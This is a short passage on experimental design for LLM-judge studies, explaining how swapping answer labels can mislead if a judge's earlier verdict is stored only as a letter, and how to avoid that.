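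Swapping the answer labels can undermine this design if the judge's earlier verdict is stored only as a letter. If the judge replied "A" before the swap, the same reply now endorses the other answer. The judge would then be defending a verdict it never gave, and its attachment to its actual verdict could cancel out in the average over both orders. To prevent this, the experimenter has to store the verdict as the full text of the answer or swap its letter along with the others.
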